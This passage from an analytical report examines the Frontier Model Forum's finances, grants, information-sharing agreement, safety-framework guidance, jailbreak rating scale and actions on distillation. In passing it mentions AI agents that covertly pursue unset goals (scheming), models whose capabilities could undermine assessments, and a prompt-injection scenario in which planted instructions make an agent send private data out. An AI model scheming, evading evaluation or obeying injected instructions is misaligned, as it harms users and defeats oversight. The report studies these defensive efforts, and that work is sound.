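The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, and is funded by members' fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure averages half a million dollars per member, a small sum for companies of this size. Programmes accounted for between 55 and 61 per cent of its spending in those years.

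American law lets trade associations lobby much more freely than charities, but the Forum says that it "does not engage in lobbying". Whether this is accurate depends on the definition of lobbying. The Forum's *Publications* page lists five written comments to US agencies between September 2024 and March 2026, including one on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. The federal law on registering lobbyists generally exempts testimony and answers to public requests for comment, but under a broader definition, any attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who has written a book on lobbying, used the broader definition on the day of the launch in an interview for the Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023). The member companies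 also have their own lobbyists, so the Forum's restraint does little to limit their influence.

### The Forum and the Partnership compared

| | The Partnership | The Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 150 companies, universities and non-profits in July 2026 | Six companies in December 2025 |
| Main subjects | Fairness, work, media, documentation and responsible release | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and advanced cyberattacks |
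| Board | Equal numbers from companies and non-profits | Representatives of the member companies |
| Income | Companies and philanthropic foundations | Fees from member companies |
| How civil society takes part | As members, directors and co-chairs of working groups | As invited experts, grant recipients and commenters |

All the Forum's members except Anthropic also belong to the Partnership, where they can discuss discrimination with campaigners. The Forum gives these companies a separate place to discuss bioweapons with their competitors.

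The Partnership's mixed membership made it difficult to agree on firm positions, which is partly why Access Now left. The Forum's members have similar businesses and a narrower subject, so they can agree on technical detail more easily. But an outsider would want to question their common interests, and nobody on the Forum's board has the job of doing so.

### The AI Safety Fund

Outsiders have a larger role in the AI Safety Fund, which the founders created in October 2023 to pay independent researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* puts the initial commitment at more than $10 million. The money came from the four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype.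 The Forum did not publish how much each gave, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from the companies. Its 2025 annual report describes the fund as a $12 million initiative.

The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, administered the fund at first, with advice from a committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers. This put some distance between the companies and the researchers studying their products. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund.

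There have been two rounds of grants:

- **The first round, in 2024,** gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The fund invited them and did not hold an open competition. They worked on tests of biological risk, on methods for measuring dangerous capabilities and on detecting deception by AI systems.
- **The second round, announced on 11 December 2025,** gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. The subjects were biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

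The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the second group of grantees and their projects. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is building monitors that look for scheming, in which AI agents covertly pursue goals their users did not set. Researchers at Morgan State University are comparing how well people carry out cyber operations with and without AI tools. A University of Toronto project concerns the role of sanctions in regulating groups of interacting language models.

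With money from the fund, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, on practical problems in virus experiments. Companies can use it to check whether a model gives novices troubleshooting help they would otherwise need an expert for. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on threats from bacteria, and in late 2025 reviewers were checking whether publishing them would be dangerous. Tests like these make careful development cheaper for every lab, including those outside the Forum.

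The fund pays only for research on models that companies have already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This matters for release decisions because recipients can write a test that a lab later runs on an unreleased model, but the grant does not let them run it themselves. The founders described the fund as an important part of fulfilling their promise to the White House to help outsiders find and report faults. That promise mentioned bounties, contests and prizes for finding weaknesses, so grants for designing tests meet it fairly loosely.

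The two rounds used about $9.2 million, which leaves less than $3 million even by the higher estimate of the fund's size. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says the remainder will go to narrow projects on urgent problems and gives no plan for raising more.

### Regulatory capture and the labs' knowledge

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Confino's article described the Forum as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby", and Fagan warned against assuming that anyone who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist. He also gave the usual argument for consulting the companies, that knowing how a lab built a model, what data it used and what emerged is very different from looking at the model from outside, and that regulators will always be behind.

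The defence is right that the companies know more than officials do, but that gap also makes regulatory capture possible, because an official who cannot judge a proposed standard may have to accept it. Fagan assigned the responsibility for preventing undue influence to policymakers, not the companies, but that is hard for an agency that relies on the companies for its facts.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, gave an economic reason to expect more regulatory capture. Leading models are expensive to train and comparatively cheap to run, so the market tends towards a few large producers, which can increase capture. They also saw an advantage in concentration, since a few dominant producers would feel less pressure to race and might take more account of the risks. People worried about racing can therefore favour the concentration that people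 worried about capture oppose. Brookings, which published the paper, disclosed that it receives support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon.

Outsiders can test part of the charge, because the Forum's comments to agencies and the standards that follow are both public. A researcher could compare the two and check whether the changes were easier for large companies to meet than for small ones. The comparison would miss private conversations between officials and individual companies.

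### Who is left out

In their joint statement of July 2023, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum promised to establish an advisory board within months, "representing a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", to help guide its strategy. They repeated the promise in October. In September 2024 the Forum's *Our mission* page still described a global board, to include academics and civil society, as a future plan. Neither the 2025 annual report nor the September 2026 version of that page mentions a board. This record supports the criticism that the Forum excludes outsiders.

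The Forum's defenders can argue that a small membership makes it safer to share sensitive material. Attackers could use a working jailbreak, or a list of dangerous biological questions that a model answers well, and an organisation with 150 members could not share either with much confidence that it would stay secret. In March 2025 the Forum proposed three levels of disclosure for biological tests, separating what companies should tell the public, what they should tell trusted experts and what they should keep to themselves. That month its members also signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Secrecy is a good reason to restrict such exchanges, but it does not explain why the board is closed, since directors can vote on strategy without seeing sensitive material.

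Outsiders do have some access. External biosafety experts attend the Forum's biology working group. In *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the Forum invited anyone to comment until 21 December 2026 on its scheme for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Forum staff will review the comments in consultation with the members.

Other critics objected to the Forum's focus. When it launched, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times that fear of machines taking over distracted people from data theft, surveillance and insecure work. The Forum's publications do concentrate on severe risks. Judging by their titles, none of the 18 issue briefs and five technical reports it had listed by the end of July 2026 is mainly about discrimination, privacy or employment, although the White House commitments covered the first two.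 But a specialised body need not cover everything, and most of the Forum's members deal with those subjects in the Partnership on AI. Whether the Forum drew public attention away from them is much harder to establish.

### Self-policing and safety-washing

Bender also said the companies were trying to avoid regulation by claiming that they could regulate themselves. The Forum does less than a self-regulating industry body, which would examine its members. Its annual report for 2024 and 2025 describes no examination of any company. Members write guidance together, and each company applies it to itself.

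This leaves the Forum open to the charge of safety-washing, which means presenting ordinary or token measures as protection against severe risks. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies advertise small environmental gestures to make a polluting business look clean. By 2022, people worried about catastrophic risks from AI were using it on the online forum LessWrong to criticize laboratories whose concern about those risks they had once welcomed. Accusations of ethics-washing had mostly come from critics of bias and surveillance, so with the newer word the complaint reached a different audience.

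It is easier to check what the Forum's members have given up than what their motives are. The grants have produced tests that labs can use, which makes it difficult to call the Forum's work a sham. But the grants are small, and none of the Forum's published criteria would require a member to delay a release. A stronger test is whether a member has ever held back a model because of a practice it agreed to at the Forum, and a company that had done this would have good reason to make it public.

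The remaining defence of the Forum, as with the Partnership, is that voluntary work lays the groundwork for law, in this case by establishing what a test for dangerous capabilities should involve. Ee and O'Brien wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether the commitments would contribute to regulation or obstruct it.

In 2024, a California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, much as several Forum members were already promising to do. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After it was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it that September. The Forum's list of public comments includes none on the bill, which is consistent with its policy on lobbying and with its members' disagreement over the bill.

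## What the Forum's members share and standardise, 2024 to 2026

While its members argued over S.B. 1047, the Forum was working on two projects that needed no legislation. It was building a channel for competitors to share sensitive information about attacks on their models, and writing guidance on safety frameworks, the published policies that set the safeguards each company requires at each level of model capability. In November 2026 it added a draft scale for rating jailbreaks.

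### The information-sharing agreement

A jailbreak that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on its rivals' models, so the company that finds it first can help the others by telling them. But that would mean giving confidential material to competitors, and antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another. Forum staff spent about a year with the members' technical experts and lawyers deciding what the companies could exchange and on what terms. All six members then signed an information-sharing agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March 2025.

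The Forum had already tried the idea on less sensitive material. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI published its reports on threats, the Forum arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about them. The agreement went further because it covered confidential exchanges. It has three categories:

| Category | Examples of what members may share | What a recipient can do with it |
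|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model fail, corrupted training data | Check its own models for the same flaw and fix it |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack | Look for the same attackers among its own users |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act autonomously | Test its own models for the same ability |

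Recipients may use the material only for certain safety and security purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, lists nine, including detecting attackers, repairing a company's own weaknesses, designing evaluations, planning for incidents, and creating training data that closes a known safety gap.

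These limits matter most for capabilities of concern. If a company learns that a rival's model has become good at finding software flaws, it gets a safety warning but also finds out how far the rival has progressed. It could respond by testing its own models more carefully or by hurrying to catch up. The agreement rules out commercial use of the information, but staff cannot forget what they have heard, and it would be very hard to prove that a company had brought forward a launch because of it.

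Sharing is voluntary, so a member can keep an embarrassing flaw to itself. Members have most reason to share information about threats they all face, such as a criminal group that moves from one company's model to another's, and less reason to disclose weaknesses in their own testing, which rivals would most need to know about to judge how careful a member is.

### Claimed results and what outsiders cannot check

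In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests about biology or computer security that could come from a scientist or an attacker. These resources included datasets for testing models and documents on how models should answer. In the May brief, the Forum claimed that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

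Neither text contains an example of such an improvement. The Forum did not publish how many items members had exchanged, how many companies had contributed and how many had only received, or how long recipients took to fix a shared flaw. The Forum has good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but a yearly count of items in each category would not help an attacker. Without such figures, outsiders cannot check the Forum's claim that the channel is useful.

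The agreement could still work despite this secrecy, because in the stag hunt described earlier a lab's choice depends on its own beliefs about its rivals rather than the public's. A member that regularly passes on jailbreaks shows the others that it is looking for them, which is modest evidence that it is being careful. But the shared information mostly concerns attackers and flaws, and a lab could share it freely while cutting short the tests on its next model.

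The Forum plans to test sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. It did not name the companies. Sharing with them would address one weakness of a six-member channel, which is that attackers can turn to a developer that has not received the warning. But each new recipient makes a leak more likely, and some may take more than they contribute.

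Governments are still outside the channel, although the Forum's founding mandate included sharing information with them. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to do so. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government. In that testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, he urged officials to strengthen existing arrangements before creating new ones.

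Meserole also argued that the hacking abilities of the newest models should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent within a year, and the leading models reached about 80 per cent. He thought policymakers had paid too little attention to the trend. His criticism is fair, but it also suggests that existing channels, including the Forum's own, had not kept officials well informed.

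### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished three activities that proposals for exchanging safety information often treat as one. To see how they differ, suppose a company discovers that a criminal group is using its model to look for weaknesses in hospital networks.

| Activity | What the company does in this case | When | Who receives the information |
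|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Describes the group's methods to other developers so that they can watch for it | Continuously, before and after any single event | Companies, researchers and governments, which also contribute |
| Incident reporting | Notifies the authority named in law, if the event meets the legal definition of an incident | Within a set period after the event | Usually a regulator, with no exchange in return |
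| Incident response | Blocks the accounts, finds out what happened, repairs the safeguards | Immediately | The company's own teams, with outside help if needed |

The Forum's main concern is that a badly designed reporting law could discourage sharing. A company would tell a rival less about a near miss if doing so created a duty to report it to a regulator. The Forum therefore recommends separating mandatory reporting from voluntary sharing, so that serious events go to the authorities and minor ones, including near misses, pass mainly through voluntary channels. It also wants lawmakers to define a reportable incident precisely and allow enough time for proper analysis. It warns that a duty to report does not give regulators the staff or skill to act on the reports.

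Much of this is sensible. A vague definition would lead some companies to report everything and others almost nothing, so a regulator could not compare them. But near misses are some of the best evidence of whether a lab is cutting corners, and under the Forum's scheme, officials would generally hear of one only if a company chose to mention it. Aviation, which the Forum cites as a model, offers another solution. American pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them.

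The Forum also recommends that companies required to report incidents help define what they must report. These companies know which events matter, but they would also benefit from a narrow definition. In slides for a workshop two days after the brief, the Forum said it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It helps members warn one another but does not collect evidence about them for anyone who could hold them to account.

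### What the reports on safety frameworks settle

The Forum began its guidance on safety frameworks with short issue briefs in 2024, then published five longer technical reports between April 2025 and February 2026. The reports cover assessing capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards, using outside assessors and managing cyber risk. By the time the Forum released the last one, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member had published a framework that treated advanced cyberattacks as a key risk.

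The frameworks share a basic procedure. A company identifies the severe risks its models might create and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for more scrutiny or stronger safeguards. It then tests its models, and if one crosses a threshold and could enable serious harm without further protection, the company adds safeguards. The framework also names who is responsible for these decisions.

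The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised much of this procedure six months before the Forum's first brief on what a framework should contain. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in the policies of twelve developers, only half of them Forum members. The others included xAI, the chip maker NVIDIA and the South Korean company Naver. The Forum's contribution was to work out some of the detail and develop a common vocabulary.

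| Subject | Common ground | Left to each company |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Some abilities should trigger more scrutiny or safeguards | The exact result that counts as crossing, and what to compare it with |
| Capability assessment | Structured tests, followed by expert analysis | Which tests to run and how much effort to spend |
| Safeguards | Stronger protection once a model could enable serious harm | Which protections to use, and how to show that they work |
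| Outside assessment | Members support some evaluation by third parties | Who assesses, what they see and whether their findings affect release |

The members have come closest to a common threshold in biology. In a May 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum described an "emerging industry consensus" on the point at which a model's biological abilities may require further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. The word "may" allows a company to conclude that its model needs neither. Still, a shared threshold makes it easier for outsiders to ask two companies why they treated similar models differently.

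Companies that agree on a threshold can still disagree about whether a model has crossed it, because they usually judge danger against a baseline, meaning what people could already do without the model. Suppose novices complete 20 per cent of a set of risky laboratory tasks with a search engine, 45 per cent with last year's best model and 55 per cent with a new one. A company that uses the search engine as its baseline would find that the new model adds 35 percentage points, while one that uses last year's model would find that it adds 10. If their shared threshold is 20 points, only the first company needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) left the choice of baseline open and suggested that companies might benefit from a common approach.

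A baseline that moves with the industry also allows standards to slip. If the threshold is 20 points above the baseline and each new model adds 10 points to the one before, no model crosses it, even after several have together added far more than 20. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had the same weakness.

The companies also differ in how they test. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), evaluations vary greatly in cost and strength of evidence. A developer's methods depend partly on the model's expected capabilities, its planned deployment, and the developer's resources. Those are reasonable considerations, but resources include time, and a company racing a rival is short of it. The guidance sets no minimum amount of testing that a company must do however close its competitors are.

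Testing may also become less reliable as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum warned that developers may have to consider capabilities that could undermine assessments. It hoped that better automated tests would identify worrying models before companies paid for expensive assessments, and that research into how models work internally would make results more trustworthy. Its thresholds report listed standard methods for measuring capabilities and checking safeguards as work in progress, so the companies had agreed to use safeguards before agreeing on how to prove that they were good enough.

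Some of the Forum's advice is more practical than a general promise to manage risk. In June 2026 it published a brief on the security of AI agents. In Meserole's summary, risk increases when one agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted material and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker could plant instructions in the untrusted material that make the agent send the private data out. For riskier uses, a developer can make sure that no single agent combines all three, though this makes the agent less useful. An engineer can follow this advice and an inspector could check that it was followed, although no such inspector exists.

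The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that company frameworks had "weak teeth". It found that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear account of who makes decisions. It credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, so the members still had no common position on outside checks a year after the Forum reported on them. The index also noted that companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, which makes it difficult to credit the Forum, rather than the law, with the improvement.

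### A common scale for jailbreaks

A disagreement over how dangerous a jailbreak is can have serious consequences for a company. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts that Anthropic briefly suspended its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 because of US export controls. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the incident showed that the industry lacked a consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. It was developing one with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all Forum members, and with other companies. Anthropic published an early draft that summer, explaining that a common scale would let developers and governments discuss each jailbreak's risk in consistent terms.

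The Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" but could not confirm whether Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version. Both frameworks resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The Forum's framework covers only jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks.

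It has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. The first two measure how serious a jailbreak is and the others how likely someone is to use it:

| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools and models already offer | The model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one action or target only | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
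| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model throughout | A novice can use it with little effort, and the model does the work |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The scores add up to a final rating from low to critical. The capability gain score also limits how far the other scores can raise or lower that rating, so a jailbreak that unlocks nothing new cannot be rated serious, however easily people can find and use it.

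Suppose a jailbreak lets a model find serious flaws in software faster than any public tool, though not as well as the same model without safeguards. A reasonable score for capability gain is 2. The jailbreak works on many programs but only for finding flaws, so scope gets 1. A skilled user has to correct the model now and then, so deployment gets 1. A specialist team found the jailbreak after weeks of paid use and has kept it private, so discovery also gets 1. The total is 5 out of 12.

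If someone posts the jailbreak online, discovery rises to 3 and the total to 7. The developer's problem is now more urgent, although the model's capabilities have not changed. If another company then releases a free model that finds the same flaws just as quickly, capability gain falls to 0. The ceiling then drops the case to the bottom of the scale, whereas plain addition would still give it 5 points, the same as when the jailbreak was secret and powerful. The Forum cautions that a score of 0 does not mean a jailbreak is harmless, only that the company should handle it through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

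The floor applies in the opposite case. A jailbreak might completely remove the effect of a model's safeguards for one narrow task but be very hard to find and use. It would score 3, 0, 0 and 0, a total of only 3, and the floor keeps it from ranking as trivial.

A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which flaws to fix first, since attackers will use whatever is easiest. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. However, the least careful developer also influences the baseline. In its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI reported very uneven safeguards among leading models, including those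 of Forum members. If one company leaves a capable model poorly protected, a jailbreak of a more careful rival's equally capable model may give attackers nothing new and so be rated less urgent.

Companies also have an interest in how the scale turns out. A scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor would help them argue against drastic government action, such as taking a model off the market, but it would also make it harder for them to play down a jailbreak that scored near the top. Much depends on who does the scoring. CNAS (2026) had proposed in June that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, do it. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, assess its severity and decide when to disclose it. This would remove the temptation for developers to underrate their own flaws, but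 the agencies would need enough skilled staff to respond quickly.

Outside researchers find many jailbreaks, but the Forum's information-sharing agreement gives them no way to tell its members. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers lacked a safe and reliable way to warn companies. Anthropic had launched a programme for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, but it covers only one company's model. A common scale would help researchers explain to several companies why a flaw matters, if those companies were willing to listen.

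The Forum advises against relying on the framework while the public consultation is open, and it plans to test the scores against different jailbreaks. Kumari writes in *Explained*, a Business Standard article, that the ratings should help organisations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. As described, they would not oblige an organisation to fix a critical vulnerability by a certain date or to withdraw the model until then.

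### Signs of distillation

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had begun sharing information about rivals that copy their models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* relayed the report and said the companies were working through the Forum.

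Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguished this from covertly copying another company's model, usually in breach of its terms of use. Copiers particularly value a model's step-by-step reasoning, which companies usually hide. To get it, they may ask the model to explain solutions to difficult problems, correct somebody else's reasoning or justify the marks it gives to an answer. Ordinary students and researchers ask for the same things, so a single request is weak evidence of copying. Companies that share information about such requests may spot a pattern that none of them could see alone.

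The security argument against distillation is that a copy inherits a model's abilities but not necessarily its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that distillation could speed up foreign rivals' progress, which state-linked hackers might then turn against the United States. He added that when developers release the copies openly, criminals of all kinds can use them without safeguards. This concern is serious for models that can find and exploit software flaws. A company might spend months building protections that a copier then bypasses by training a new model on the original's answers.

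The companies also have a clear commercial reason to oppose distillation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, US authorities estimate that the practice costs American labs billions of dollars in lost revenue each year. City AM described the companies as protecting their commercial edge against cheaper Chinese models, and reported that OpenAI had warned the US administration about DeepSeek. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to models whose weights they keep private, and distillation threatens that business even if no one uses the copy to commit a crime.

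The Forum's definition of unauthorised distillation does not separate security concerns from commercial ones. Its brief calls those who distil without permission "malicious actors", a phrase that could cover a hostile intelligence service or a start-up that wants a cheaper chatbot. The common targets it lists include advanced coding, which bears directly on cyberattacks, and general reasoning, which is the main thing the companies sell. The information-sharing agreement covers threats of unauthorised access to models and restricts use of the shared material to safety and security, and the companies could reasonably argue that covert distillation falls within it. They might find it harder to explain why they should exchange information about a rival that copied a model but added good safeguards of its own.

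Both motives are probably at work, and the security argument can be sound even though the companies also profit from it. If security matters more to them, they would be expected to focus on copiers that seek dangerous abilities or release unprotected models, and less on those that merely undercut their prices. Outsiders cannot check this because the exchanges are confidential.

Distillation can also raise or lower the pressure to race. A lab whose rivals can copy it cheaply keeps a smaller lead, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model a smaller lead encourages risk. Limiting distillation could give a leading lab more time to be careful, but it would also make a lead more profitable, which gives every lab a stronger reason to seek one. A rival that depends on distillation also cannot easily get ahead by copying alone, so a leader that delays a model for safety delays the copies too.

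This is the first known case in which Forum members cooperated against competitors, not only attackers. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, but did not limit the request to distillation.

### Where each activity sits on the ladder

On the ladder of cooperation described earlier, the Forum's work reaches from shared research to the edge of common standards.

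| Activity | Rung | Why it goes no higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund grants | Shared research | Members need not use the resulting tests |
| Information-sharing agreement | Exchange of information | Each member chooses what to disclose |
| Signs of distillation | Exchange of information | They concern the conduct of outsiders, not members |
| Reports on safety frameworks | Exchange of information, with the beginnings of a standard | Each company sets its own tests and limits |
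| Biosafety threshold | Common standards, in outline | Crossing it may or may not lead to new safeguards |
| Jailbreak Rating Framework | Common standards, in draft | It rates flaws in models, not the care a company takes |

No company can clearly breach this guidance, because none of it requires a particular action. It could become binding if a legislature or regulator adopted it, as some of its defenders hope. The Frontier Model Forum has, for instance, commented on the US standards agency's plans for a standard on testing AI systems. Until a legislature or regulator adopts the guidance, a member that ignored all 23 briefs and reports would break no Forum rule that the public can see.

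The Forum does not audit its members and has announced no penalties, so the probability of detection q and the penalty P are both still zero, as they were at the Partnership. The information its members share might be enough to keep labs careful in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The members have not agreed on the pace of development either. Judging by their titles, none of the Forum's publications up to September 2026 concerns it, a joint pause or help for a rival that is close to a dangerous breakthrough. The agreement does let members warn one another about capabilities of concern. Such a warning could give several labs a reason to slow down at the same time, but each would have to decide alone.

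## Whether cooperation reduced racing on safety, 2023 to 2026

The Forum's members warn one another about attackers and are drafting common terms, but each company still decides for itself how much care to take. The industry bodies' effect on racing therefore has to be judged by what the companies did when a rival was close behind.

### What would count as evidence

Meetings and published policies are weak evidence that cooperation eased the pressure to race, because a lab can have both while cutting its tests short. The labs' conduct is better evidence. If cooperation had eased the pressure, a company would keep its safeguards after a rival released a comparable model without them, give its testers the same amount of time whether or not a competitor was about to launch, and sometimes slow the training or release of a model because of test results.

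A company may do any of these things for reasons unrelated to an industry body, such as a new law, an accident or a worried customer. To credit the Partnership or the Forum, one would also need some idea of what the company would have done without it.

### The Seoul commitments

Governments, rather than industry bodies, obtained the most demanding joint promise AI companies made in these years. On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* listed large American developers among them, along with Mistral AI, Naver, the Emirati company G42 and the Chinese company Zhipu. Four more companies signed later.

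*Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, sets out what the companies promised. Each would publish a safety framework stating the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable and how it would stay below them. It would release the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. If safeguards could not keep a risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model, and the promise made no exception for cases where rivals went ahead.

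By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed nor published a framework.

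The companies that did publish safety frameworks produced similar documents. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and two years later a dozen companies on three continents had one. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, written by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson for the British government's AI Security Institute, describes common practices in assessing risks, reducing them and governing the process. This convergence is some of the better evidence that coordination had an effect. The Forum's reports on frameworks may have contributed, but the Seoul promise and imitation among companies also made the frameworks more alike.

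### How far the frameworks bind the companies

A shared format does not show how much a company has promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored all 12 frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their 65 criteria fell into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

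A framework could score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

| Company | Forum member | Overall score | Score for governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | 35% |
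| G42 | No | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | No | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | No | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | No | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | No | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | No | 8% | 7% |

The median score among the 12 companies was 18 per cent. Scores were low partly because the benchmark compared a new field with industries that have managed dangerous equipment for decades. But a company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had already adopted on each point would have scored 54 per cent. Spreading good practice is one of the Forum's main purposes, yet its own members had left much of it uncopied. Amazon scored 74 per cent for describing how it would keep its models secure, while Meta scored 10 per cent. Anthropic had a named officer responsible for carrying out its policy, while eight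 of the 12 companies scored zero on that point.

The frameworks were weakest on pausing, where racing matters most. Ten of the 12 companies explained reasonably clearly how they decide whether a model goes ahead. But although they had promised at Seoul to stop if risks were too high, most used phrases such as "as appropriate" about pausing and left the final decision to executives.

The Forum members' overall scores averaged 24 per cent, and the other companies' averaged 14 per cent. This gap is weak evidence of the Forum's effect, because its members are among the largest developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before the Forum issued any guidance on them. G42, which is not a member, scored higher than four members, although the researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

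The study measured what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4 without the promised report on test results. The model's results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft, and the final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. xAI may have decided that they were badly chosen, but it gave no explanation that would let outsiders tell whether it had instead removed them to accommodate Grok 4.

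Other assessments also count research and published test results, and they rank some companies differently. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study but lower in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. The July 2026 edition of the index again placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top, with Anthropic leading in five of the six areas graded.

### Clauses that depend on a rival's conduct

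Several frameworks let a company change its own safeguards in response to a competitor's behaviour, which is close to the opposite of a common standard that holds when a rival moves first. OpenAI added an explicit clause in April 2025, writing in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

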